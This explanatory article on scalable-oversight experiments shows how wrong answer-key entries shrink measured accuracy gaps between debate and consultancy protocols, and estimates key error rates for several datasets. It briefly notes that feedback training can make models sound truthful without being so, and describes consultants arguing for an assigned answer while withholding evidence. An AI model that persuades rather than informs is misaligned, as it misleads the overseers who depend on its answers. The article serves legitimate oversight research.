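# How Errors in the Answer Key Shrink Measured Differences Between AI Oversight Protocols

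## What do oversight experiments measure, and what does the answer key do?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. It arises because companies train language models partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains models to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

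Researchers have therefore designed protocols, fixed procedures by which a judge reaches a verdict, hoping that some will let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. A protocol that makes judges more accurate could supply better training signals, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests that use. So far the evidence comes from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

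Oversight experiments compare protocols by counting how often the judge's verdict matches an answer key, the answers the experimenters treat as correct. A large key probably contains some wrong answers, and their effect on the comparison is easy to misjudge.

### Why the experimenters need known answers

Nobody can directly grade the supervision of a superhuman system, because nobody knows the right verdicts. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on a smaller version of the problem. One of her examples was GPT-3, a language model of the time, which had absorbed a lot of knowledge about illness but did not reliably use it to give good health advice. She asked whether people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice out of it.

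Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the proposal into an experimental design known as sandwiching. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts work with the model and may take no help from the experts, including written material. The experts take part only at the end, when they assess how well the non-experts did. In their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues left the experts out, reasoning that non-experts' answers to multiple-choice questions can be scored against an existing set of answers. This answer key replaces the experts, so the scores can be no more trustworthy than its entries.

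A suitable question is one that the judge can't answer unaided but whose answer the experimenters can vouch for. Michael and colleagues met both requirements by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read the text that each question was about. They used questions about old science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. General knowledge is of little use to the judge because the stories are fiction, but anyone can check an answer by reading the story, which takes about half an hour. As a further safeguard, the researchers kept only questions that all of the dataset's annotators had answered correctly when given unlimited time.

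Other experiments hide no information and rely on the difficulty of the questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, logic and hard science questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses expert-level reasoning problems. These questions are closer to the situation that worries people, but a lay reader can no longer check the answer key by reading a story.

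### One question under three protocols

"The Cool War", one of the QuALITY stories, follows a Russian spy named Pashkov who sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The answer key lists option A, that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Option B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In unassisted judging, the judge sees only the question and the two options. Michael and colleagues did not run this protocol separately, but they asked judges for their probabilities before any argument began. Three of the four judges who met this question started at 50% for each option, and the fourth put 60% on A because it seemed "more like a government tactic". That hunch alone would have counted as a correct verdict, which is why a comparison needs an unassisted baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues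 (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that without one, nobody can tell whether a judge's accuracy after a debate came from the debate or from what the judge already believed.

In the debate on this question, two people who had read the story each defended one option. They wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns, supporting their claims with short verified quotations, while the judge asked questions and updated the probabilities after each round. Debater B relied on Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave B a 70% probability. Debater A then quoted passages showing that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans' room and planted it in a stolen car, after which the Cubans were arrested. Debater B had no answer to this,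 and the judge ended the debate after three rounds with a 99% probability on A.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one option, chosen at random. On this question the consultant was assigned B and quoted the same line about disturbances several times. When asked what an opponent would say, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but called A a tough sell. The consultant even quoted the moment when the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket, but never said where the invoice ended up. After eleven speeches the judge wrongly chose B with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence.

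If the draw had gone the other way, the consultant would have argued for the truth. In another session on the same question, GPT-4, the AI model that served as consultant, drew A, and the judge finished at 99% for A. A fair score for consultancy therefore has to cover both cases. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran every consultancy question twice, once for each option, and averaged the results. A judge who believes every consultant then scores 50%, the same as guessing. This setup is deliberately harsh, since real AI systems are not wrong half the time, but the basic situation is ordinary. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

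### Scoring a verdict

The judge's verdict is the option with the higher final probability. A verdict scores one if it matches the answer key and zero otherwise. A protocol's accuracy is its average score over all its sessions. The debate about Pashkov scored one and the human consultancy scored zero.

Now imagine that whoever compiled the key had listed B by mistake. Nothing in either session changes. The debate judge, who worked out the truth, scores zero, and the judge whom the consultant misled scores one. With two options, one of them true, a wrong entry reverses every score on that question:

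| | Key lists the true answer | Key lists the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the true answer | scored right | scored wrong |
| Judge picks the false answer | scored wrong | scored right |

Real errors can be messier than the simple reversal in the table. Another QuALITY question asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story titled "Rx". The judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", and the key marks "Unknown" as correct. In the story, the answer is medicine and surgery, so both options are wrong. One debater told the judge this immediately, then discussed what the question writer might have been thinking. The judge, by then confused, put 60% on "Unknown", and the verdict was scored as correct. The simple reversal is still the natural place to start, because one can work out its consequences exactly.

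The key error rate, ε, is the share of questions whose listed answer is wrong. If 10 of 100 listed answers are wrong, ε is 0.10. The errors are random if the chance that a listed answer is wrong does not depend on the question's difficulty, the protocol the judge used or the judge's verdict.

The true gap, Δ, is the difference between two protocols' accuracies measured against a perfect answer key. If debate would score 80% and consultancy 70%, the true gap is 10 percentage points. The observed gap, Δ*, is the difference measured against the key the experimenters actually have.

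### Questions, judges and the key

An observed gap can differ from the true one for several reasons, one of which is chance in which questions are drawn. On a set of 100 questions, a protocol with a long-run accuracy of 80% will typically score within about 4 points of 80, and occasionally 8 or more points away, because some sets suit it better than others.

Judges also vary in ability, sometimes widely. Bowman and colleagues had five people answer general-knowledge and professional exam questions without help. One got 84% right, against 57% for the other four, and the researchers excluded that person because the design calls for non-experts. If one such judge lands in the debate group and none in the consultancy group, debate will look better than it is.

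Adding questions averages out chance variation in which questions were sampled, and adding judges averages out differences between people, but neither corrects errors in the answer key. If one entry in ten is wrong at random, a flawless judge scores about 90% whether there are 100 questions or 10,000. A larger experiment only estimates that wrong figure more precisely.

### Telling a gap from luck

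An unpaired design uses different questions for each protocol, such as 100 for debate and 100 others for consultancy. A paired design uses the same 100 questions for both, so neither protocol can benefit from an easier set. If only debate gives the right verdict on 20 of them and only consultancy does on 10, the gap is 10 points and the disagreement rate, ψ, is 30%. With human judges, pairing usually means using two different people per question, since someone who has seen the debate about Pashkov already knows about the invoice. Carro and colleagues paired debate with unassisted judging by having each participant pick an answer before reading the debate and again afterwards.

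In the unpaired case, debate scores 80 out of 100 and consultancy scores 70 out of 100. If the two protocols were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. This probability, 0.10, is the p-value. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant. Kenton and colleagues use the same threshold. For one of their judge models, debate's advantage over unassisted judging was significant (p = 0.037), but for another the difference was not (p = 0.1).

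A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, 95% of such ranges would contain the quantity that the study estimates. For 80% against 70%, the interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +22 points. With 400 questions per protocol and the same percentages, it would run from about 4 to 16. The usual formula accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the key, so when the key has errors, the interval estimates the expected observed gap, which may differ from the true gap. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, which is seldom quite true. Michael and colleagues asked several questions about the same story, and their pool of judges changed over the months, so they ran extra checks, including one that allowed for differences between judges.

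Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant gap when a true gap of a stated size exists. If the true accuracies are 80% and 70% and the answer key is perfect, an unpaired study with 100 questions per protocol has only about 37% power, so it will miss the ten-point gap more often than it finds it. With 300 questions per protocol, power rises to about 81%. Careful researchers calculate power beforehand. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), for example, recruited 192 participants for *Confirmation bias* after calculating that this would give them 85% power to detect a small effect in one of their main comparisons.

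Random errors in the answer key make all of this harder because they shrink the gap that a study is looking for, even when the share of wrong entries is the same for both protocols. Suppose one entry in ten is wrong. Judges in both debates and consultancies then lose credit for some correct verdicts, but the two scores do not fall by the same amount, and a true gap of 10 points is measured, on average, as 8. By contrast, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still gives the correct difference between two people's weights.

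## How much does a wrong key shrink the gap between two protocols?

Suppose the debate judges reach the true verdict on 80 of 100 questions, the consultancy judges reach it on 70, and 10 of the 100 entries in the key are wrong at random. About 8 of the 80 true verdicts in debate fall on questions with a wrong entry and are marked incorrect, which leaves 72. About 2 of the 20 false verdicts also fall on questions with a wrong entry. When there are only two options, a false verdict must match a wrong entry, so these 2 are marked correct and debate scores about 74. The same count for consultancy gives 63 + 3 = 66, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 8.

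To do this for any numbers, write a for a protocol's accuracy under a perfect key and a* for its expected accuracy under the key actually used. A true verdict scores with probability 1 − ε and a false one with probability ε, so

a* = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

Subtracting one protocol's score from the other's removes the lone ε, which is the same for both, and leaves

Δ* = (1 − 2ε)Δ.

The multiplier 1 − 2ε is the attenuation factor. It doesn't depend on how accurate the protocols are, so a gap between 60% and 50% shrinks in the same proportion as a gap between 80% and 70%.

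| Key error rate | Attenuation factor | Average measured size of a 10-point gap | Average score of a flawless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 9.6 points | 98% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 9 points | 95% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 8 points | 90% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 6 points | 80% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 4 points | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 points | 50% |

Random key errors reduce each protocol's lead over guessing by the same fraction. Debate scores 30 points above 50% and loses 6 of those points, while consultancy scores 20 points above 50% and loses 4. A judge who tosses a coin still scores 50%, because a coin matches half the entries of any key on average.

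### Why the error rate counts twice

A key with 10% errors shrinks a 10-point gap by 20%, to 8 points. The reduction is twice the error rate because a wrong entry reverses that question's contribution to the gap instead of just removing it.

In the paired design, as before, only debate is right on 20 questions and only consultancy is right on 10. The two verdicts are the same on the other 70, so those questions add nothing to the gap whatever the key lists. About 2 of debate's 20 wins have a wrong entry, and consultancy gets those points instead. About 1 of consultancy's 10 wins has a wrong entry, and debate gets that point. Debate now appears to win 19 questions and consultancy 11, a gap of 8 points. If the experimenters had thrown out the wrong entries and still divided by 100, debate would have won 18 and consultancy 9, a gap of 9 points. So one ε stands for the points that the better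 protocol loses and the other for the points that its rival gains. The disagreement rate is still 30%, because with two options the errors only move wins from one protocol to the other.

A noisy key shrinks the gap on average, but in a small experiment a particular key can exaggerate it. With independent errors at a 10% rate, about 3 of the 30 disagreements will have a wrong entry. If all three are consultancy's wins, debate appears to win 23 to 7 and the observed gap is 16 points, well above the true gap of 10. If all three are debate's wins, the count is 17 to 13 and the gap is 4. The observed gap on these 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points around its average of 8.

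### More options and free answers

When a question has only two options, a false verdict always matches a wrong entry. With more options, the judge may pick one false answer while the key lists another. Let c be the probability that a false verdict on a question with a wrong entry matches that entry. True verdicts are still marked correct with probability 1 − ε, but false ones are marked correct with probability εc, so the attenuation factor becomes 1 − ε(1 + c).

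Two options make c equal to 1, which gives back 1 − 2ε. If there are k options and the wrong entries are spread evenly over the k − 1 false ones, c is 1/(k − 1), and the factor is

1 − kε/(k − 1).

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the same factor for image classifiers, using error rates instead of accuracies. With a 10% key error rate, the factor is about 0.87 for four options and 0.89 for ten. When the judge writes a free answer, such as a number, there are so many possible wrong answers that c is close to zero. The factor is then about 1 − ε, so a 10% key error rate shrinks a 10-point gap only to about 9 points.

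Assuming an even spread is a little optimistic, because people tend to make the same mistakes, and whoever compiled the key may have made the one the judge later makes. If half of the false verdicts on questions where the key is wrong repeated the key's mistake, c would be 0.5 and the factor for free answers would drop from 0.90 to 0.85. Since c is always between 0 and 1, the factor stays between 1 − 2ε and 1 − ε as long as c is the same for both protocols. With 10% random errors in the key, a true gap of 10 points would therefore measure 8 to 9 points on average.

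With an even spread, key errors don't change a score of 1/k, which is what guessing would earn on questions with k options (50% with two options and 25% with four). They lower any higher score towards 1/k.

### Questions with no right answer

For some questions, such as the one about the Red and Green Doctors, neither verdict is true, so no entry in the key would be correct and none can reverse the scores.

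If verdicts on such questions are unrelated to the key, each protocol matches the key about half the time, and the questions contribute nothing to the gap in either direction. Let f be the share of questions with a reversed entry, let u be the share with no right answer among the options, and take Δ to be the gap on questions that do have one. The sound questions contribute (1 − f − u)Δ and the reversed ones contribute −fΔ. Together these give

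Δ* = (1 − 2f − u)Δ.

A question with no right answer shrinks the gap half as much as a reversed one. If all of a key's 10% errors are reversals, the gap is multiplied by 0.80, and if all of them are questions with no right answer, it is multiplied by 0.90. With 4% reversed and 6% unanswerable, debate would score 75.8% and consultancy 67.2%, a gap of 8.6 points. If someone checks a key and reports only the total share of bad entries, readers can't tell how much the gap shrinks, because that also depends on how many of those questions offered a right answer.

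The factor also depends on how the experimenters built the questions. Suppose they start from a four-option dataset in which 10% of the listed answers are wrong, and cut each question to two options by keeping the listed answer and one other, picked at random. When the listed answer is wrong, the true answer is kept only a third of the time. So about 3.3% of the questions are reversed and 6.7% are unanswerable, and the factor is 0.87, the same as if the judge had seen all four options. But experimenters who want hard questions will keep the most plausible alternative instead of a random one. When the listed answer is wrong, that alternative is quite likely to be the true answer, so keeping it turns unanswerable questions into reversed ones and pushes the factor towards 0.80.

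### One quantity with several histories

All these attenuation factors are versions of Youden's J, a quantity from medical testing that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Scoring verdicts against a key works as a diagnostic test for true verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of true verdicts that score a point, and its specificity is the share of false verdicts that score nothing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites Peirce (1884) and Youden (1950) for the quantity.

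A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that comes out positive equally often for the sick and the healthy has a J of 0, however high its sensitivity. With two options, sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − ε, so J is 1 − 2ε. With free answers, only sensitivity falls. Unanswerable questions behave like coin tosses, which lower both sensitivity and specificity by u/2, so J becomes 1 − 2f − u.

In the medical literature, Bross (1954) found in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* that classification errors can badly bias the estimated proportions and that they reduce the power of the usual significance tests. A 2 × 2 table might have a row for each treatment and columns for recovered and not recovered, and the standard tests assume that every patient is in the correct cell. That assumption is safe when the columns are "lived" and "died" but poor when they depend on a difficult diagnosis.

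*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives a formula for this shrinkage, which it credits to a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb. The apparent difference between two groups' disease rates is the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If a study misses 10% of the sick and wrongly diagnoses 10% of the healthy, the factor is 0.8, the same as for a two-option key with 10% errors. The 1968 paper also allows for mistakes about which group a person belongs to, such as recording a smoker as a non-smoker. With two groups of equal size and 10% errors of every kind, only 64% of the true difference remains. Oversight experiments avoid this second loss because the experimenters know whether each judge read a debate.

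*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) reached the same expression from a different problem. It imagined a customs official who learns to spot smugglers from examples, some of which carry the wrong label. Each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε, below one half, independently of the others. A candidate rule that misjudges a share d of travellers will disagree with a share d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε of the labels, which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)d. The perfect rule disagrees with a share ε, because it contradicts every wrong label. When 10% of labels are wrong, a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 26% of the labels and agrees with 74%, which matches debate's score.

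Angluin and Laird showed that, given enough examples, the official can still find a good rule by picking the one that disagrees least with the labels. This works when ε is below one half because 1 − 2ε is then positive, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes an ordering. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) treats this preserved ordering as the central fact about random label noise.

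In oversight experiments, a better protocol therefore has the higher expected score even when 30% of a two-option key is wrong at random. The tolerance is greater with more options and evenly spread errors, and Toner and Storkey put the limit at (k − 1)/k for k options, or 75% for four. They use this to decide when to stop training an image classifier, which only requires knowing which version is best. For the same reason, an experimenter who had unlimited questions and only wanted to rank protocols could ignore random key errors. The errors matter when the number of questions is limited or the experimenter needs to know the size of the gap.

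The guarantee is weaker when the errors are less uniform. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the error rate depend on which answer is true. As long as the correct label is still the most common one for each true answer, a perfect classifier gets the highest expected score, 1 − ε. This result doesn't cover comparisons between two imperfect classifiers, and with uneven errors the better one may not score higher.

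The algebra has appeared most recently in work on AI graders, language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.6. Two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would receive average scores of 78% and 72%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6. Because this grader has a higher error rate on incorrect answers than on correct ones, it overrates any model whose accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above it.

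Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, but in an oversight experiment an AI grader may be comparing free-form answers with a key that is itself sometimes wrong. If the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer really matches the key, the shrinkage factors for the key and the grader multiply. For example, a key with 10% errors gives a factor of 0.9 for free-form answers, and a grader that is right 95% of the time on both matches and mismatches also has a J of 0.9, so 81% of the true gap remains.

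### Error reductions shrink differently

Researchers often describe an improvement as a proportion, such as when a protocol "halves the error rate". Random errors in the answer key distort these claims, and how much depends on how good the protocols already are.

Suppose debate is 90% accurate and consultancy 80%, so debate makes half as many errors, 10% against 20%. With two options and a 5% key error rate, the observed accuracies are 86% and 77%. The accuracy gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, as the formula predicts. But the observed error rates are 14% and 23%, so debate appears to reduce errors by 39% instead of 50%. The standalone ε in the formula adds 5 points to both error rates. It cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, but it changes their ratio because it raises the smaller rate proportionally more.

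When both protocols are very accurate, errors in the key hide most of the relative difference between their error rates. If the true accuracies are 99% and 98%, debate again halves the errors, but the observed error rates are 5.9% and 6.8%, which looks like a reduction of only 13%. Most of the errors the experimenters would attribute to the judges are errors in the key.

Epidemiologists know this as a problem of rare events. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 10% of people exposed to a risk have an event, against 5% of the unexposed, so the true relative risk is 2. If the records detect 90% of events and wrongly show an event for 5% of the people who had none, the observed relative risk is 1.46. The ratio falls because of the false alarms among the many people who had no event. When a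 protocol is accurate, its errors are the rare events, and the false alarms are correct verdicts scored as errors because the answer key is wrong.

Errors in the key can change the ratio of two protocols' error rates while leaving the ratio of their accuracies almost unchanged. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows that if specificity is perfect, the ratio of two success rates is unbiased while the difference between them shrinks. Free answers come close to this case, because a false answer almost never matches the key. Under a key with 10% errors, accuracies of 80% and 70% become 72% and 63%, and both pairs have a ratio of 1.14. The ratio of the error rates changes from 20:30 to 28:37.

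In a drug trial that Cappelleri and Chambers reanalysed, 48% of men on sildenafil and 14% on placebo counted as having normal function. Correcting for the questionnaire's sensitivity of 0.97 and specificity of 0.88 raised the difference from 34 points to about 40. The ratio of the two rates rose from 3.5 to nearly 19, because the corrected placebo rate was only about 2%. When the answer key may be wrong, the difference in accuracy between protocols is a safer measure than the ratio, because random errors in the key shrink the difference by the same factor at every level of accuracy.

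### Dividing by the factor

If the key error rate is known, experimenters can undo the average shrinkage. Solving the first formula for a gives (a* − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 74% back into 80% and 66% back into 70%. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2ε gives the true gap, 8/0.8 = 10 points. The general form, for any sensitivity and specificity, is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen (1978) described it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill.

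The correction occasionally gives impossible answers. In a second analysis of the sildenafil trial, the questionnaire's sensitivity was 0.74, but 76% of the men on the drug counted as having improved. Correcting for this gave 116.5 improved men out of 112. Likewise, if a protocol scored 93% on two-option questions and the experimenters assumed a key error rate ε of 10%, the corrected accuracy would be 104%. Either the protocol scored high by chance or the assumed rate is too high. If the errors are random, no protocol can have an expected score above 1 − ε, so a reliable score of 95% on many questions is evidence that at most about 5% of the entries are wrong.

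The correction can't make a gap easier to detect. In an unpaired study with 200 questions per protocol, observed accuracies of 74% and 66%, and a known key error rate of 10%, the standard error of the gap is about 4.6 points. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of questions to another. Dividing the gap by 0.8 also divides its standard error and both ends of its confidence interval by 0.8.

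| | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap ÷ standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy key, uncorrected | 8 | 4.6 | −0.9 to 16.9 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| Noisy key, corrected | 10 | 5.7 | −1.2 to 21.2 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| Perfect key | 10 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 18.4 | 2.32 | 0.02 |

The correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.8, so their ratio, which determines significance, stays the same. An interval that included zero before the correction still includes it afterwards. With a perfect key, the same study would have found a significant gap. The correction gets the size of the gap right on average, but it can't remove the randomness that wrong entries add to the scores, because it doesn't identify which entries are wrong. Recovering the lost power requires more questions or a better key.

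The variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, has J squared in the denominator for this reason. The squared term is easy to overlook. Gullen and colleagues suggested that researchers who know the error rates could correct the observed rates and then apply the usual statistical techniques, reaching the planned power without a larger sample. In the example, that would mean treating the corrected rates of 80% and 70% as if they had been measured with a perfect key, and reporting p = 0.02. The test would detect more real differences, but it would also report many that don't exist. If both protocols were truly 75% accurate, it would declare a significant difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

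In practice, somebody has to estimate the error rate. If a check of 100 randomly chosen two-option entries finds 10 reversed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. An observed gap of 8 points then corresponds to a true gap of roughly 9 to 12 points, before counting chance variation in the gap itself. Formulas such as those of Edwards and colleagues and Lee and colleagues add terms for this uncertainty. The terms matter most when J is small, because the correction divides by J. Fiedler measured a J of only 0.09 for one AI grader marking a model's answers to biology questions, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the estimate by about eleven.

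A single factor can also correct a gap only if it is the same for both protocols. A key with random errors meets this condition by definition, but an AI grader may not. The grader with a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers had a J of 0.38 on another's. Fiedler found that applying the same correction to both models in the biology comparison could turn a true advantage into a confident estimate of a disadvantage.

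## How often are the keys wrong, and how much of debate's advantage could they hide?

Correcting a published gap between protocols requires the error rate of the answer key, which most oversight studies don't report. Rechecks of the underlying datasets provide some of this information. For the best-known experiments in which debate beat consultancy, the evidence suggests that wrong and ambiguous entries hide roughly one or two points of a ten-point advantage. That is smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of questions and judges. Some other keys are much less accurate.

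### What the rechecks found

Much of the evidence for debate comes from the QuALITY dataset, so its answer key matters most. QuALITY had one group of readers answer each four-option question after 45 seconds with the story, and another group answer with unlimited time. On the hard questions, which most of the hurried readers got wrong, the unhurried readers matched the key 89% of the time. The other 11% includes careless reading as well as errors in the key, so it isn't the key's error rate.

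The debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues provided a better measurement. After each debate, the debaters, who knew the story, rated the answer marked correct in the key from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). They gave a 3, meaning disputable, in 10% of the ratings, a 2 in 1%, and a 1 in 2%. So about 3% of the marked answers looked wrong and another 10% looked ambiguous, even though every unhurried reader, three or five per question, had agreed with the key.

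This can happen even when the readers are unanimous, because they only had to pick the best of four options, whereas the debaters had to say whether the answer was correct. Every unhurried reader of "Rx" chose "Unknown" for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors, presumably because they could tell which answer the question writer wanted.

MMLU is a large collection of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had people re-annotate 100 questions from each subject to create MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, no correct option, several correct options, or wording too unclear to answer. The errors are heavily concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had one.

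The factor for MMLU depends on how many of the faulty questions have a right answer among the options. Suppose an experimenter cuts each question to the marked answer and one random alternative. If the marked answer is wrong in every faulty question but one of the other three options is right, the factor is 0.91. If none of the faulty questions has a right answer, it is 0.94. Questions with two right options do less harm, because the random alternative is usually false. The factor would be much lower for a study that drew only on virology, between 0.24 and 0.43.

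GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Rein and colleagues (2023) report in *GPQA* that other experts in the same field agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that those experts recognised in retrospect. The remaining 26% is a rough ceiling on the share of wrong entries in the key. If all of those entries were wrong, the factor would be about 0.65 for questions with two options, the key's answer and a random alternative. The real factor is probably well above that, because many of the disagreements were surely the experts' own unrecognised mistakes.

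Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, shows how many errors a key can contain when almost nobody is able to check it. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its literature-search system looked for published evidence on each answer, and human experts reviewed a sample of the findings. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers conflict with peer-reviewed research. The exam's creators put the rate of expert disagreement at about 15% for all the public questions and about 18% for those in biology, chemistry and health. Most of the questions ask for a short free answer, so the factor is close to 1 − ε. For roughly the same subjects, that gives about 0.71 using FutureHouse's estimate and 0.82 using the creators' estimate.

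The way people build hard datasets partly explains these error rates. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models answered "wrongly", but a model that gives the true answer to a question with a false key also counts as wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and models solve 90% of the others. The filter keeps 97 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 bad ones, raising the error rate from 3% to about 24%. Choosing QuALITY questions that hurried readers miss also raises the error rate. Requiring all unhurried readers to agree with the key lowers it, and Humanity's Last Exam had no check of comparable strength.

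| Key | Who rechecked it | What the figure counts | Share | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, hard questions with unanimous readers | Debaters who had read the story | Wrong (3%) and ambiguous (10%) answers | 13% | 0.84, two options |
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | Wrong, missing, multiple and unclear answers | 6.5% | 0.91–0.94, two options |
| GPQA, full set | Experts in the same field | Disagreement with the key, less admitted mistakes | up to 26% | 0.65 or higher, two options |
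| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | Answers that conflict with published research | 29% | 0.71, free answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all public questions | The exam's creators | Expert disagreement | 15% | 0.85, free answers |

### The human debates

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the answer marked correct in 84% of 154 debates between humans and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04).

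The debaters' ratings can be used in the earlier formula for mixed errors. If the 3% of answers rated 1 or 2 are treated as reversed entries and the 10% rated 3 as questions with no right answer, the factor is 1 − 2(0.03) − 0.10 = 0.84. The researchers counted each 3 as an even chance of a correct answer and put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. If that ceiling is 1 − ε, then ε is 7.5% and the factor is 0.85. With either factor, the observed gap of 10 points implies a true gap of about 12. On questions that do have a right answer, debate would score 90.5% and consultancy 78.6%.

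Twelve points is probably a little too high, because judges may have done better than chance on the ambiguous questions. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked, and they explained to everyone how the questions were written. A judge could therefore be marked correct on a bad question by guessing what the writer intended, as happened with "Rx". The researchers note that the real ceiling may therefore be above 92.5%.

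Their analysis of mistakes supports the suspicion. They reviewed every human session that a judge got wrong, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, to find the causes. They tagged 3 of the debates (13%) and 1 of the consultancies (4%) as "bad question", meaning a false presupposition or a plainly wrong answer. Those counts fit a key with 3% of its entries reversed, which one would expect to have spoiled about 4 debates and 2 consultancies.

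The ambiguous questions fit less well. If judges had matched the key only half the time on 10% of the questions, ambiguity would have caused about 8 mismatches in debates and 5 in consultancies. But the tags for questions that turn on slight differences in meaning, or that require large guesses beyond the text, cover at most 3 debates and 2 consultancies. These numbers are tiny, and the tags are a matter of judgement. Still, if judges matched the key as often on ambiguous questions as on sound ones, only the 3% of reversed entries would shrink the gap, the factor would be 0.94, and the true gap would be 10.6 points.

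The two best judges matched the key in all 36 human debates they judged between them, which also suggests that good judges lost few points to errors in the key. If those errors capped expected accuracy at 92.5%, even flawless judges would match the key in all 36 debates only about 6% of the time. The perfect record is less surprising than that figure implies, because these two judges were picked out as the best after the fact.

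If judges aim at the question writer's intention, a judge who predicts the marked answer to a bad question has succeeded at the task as Michael and colleagues defined it. The key can't be wrong for that task, so the 10-point gap needs no correction. But the gap then measures how well debate helps people predict a key, which is slightly different from how well it helps them find the truth. A user who asks an AI system an ambiguous question has no question writer whose intentions a debater could appeal to.

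### The same stories under a stricter filter

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and kept human judges. In their main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 QuALITY questions, split roughly evenly between debate and consultancy. Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate's lead was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048).

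The factor of 0.84 from the human debates doesn't apply to this study, because Khan and colleagues filtered the questions more strictly. Besides unanimous agreement with the key, they required every unhurried reader to call the question answerable and unambiguous, and the question writer's own answer to match the one the readers voted for. They also reviewed each question and its two options by hand. This should have removed many of the questions that debaters in the earlier experiment rated 3, but it may have missed errors that all the readers shared.

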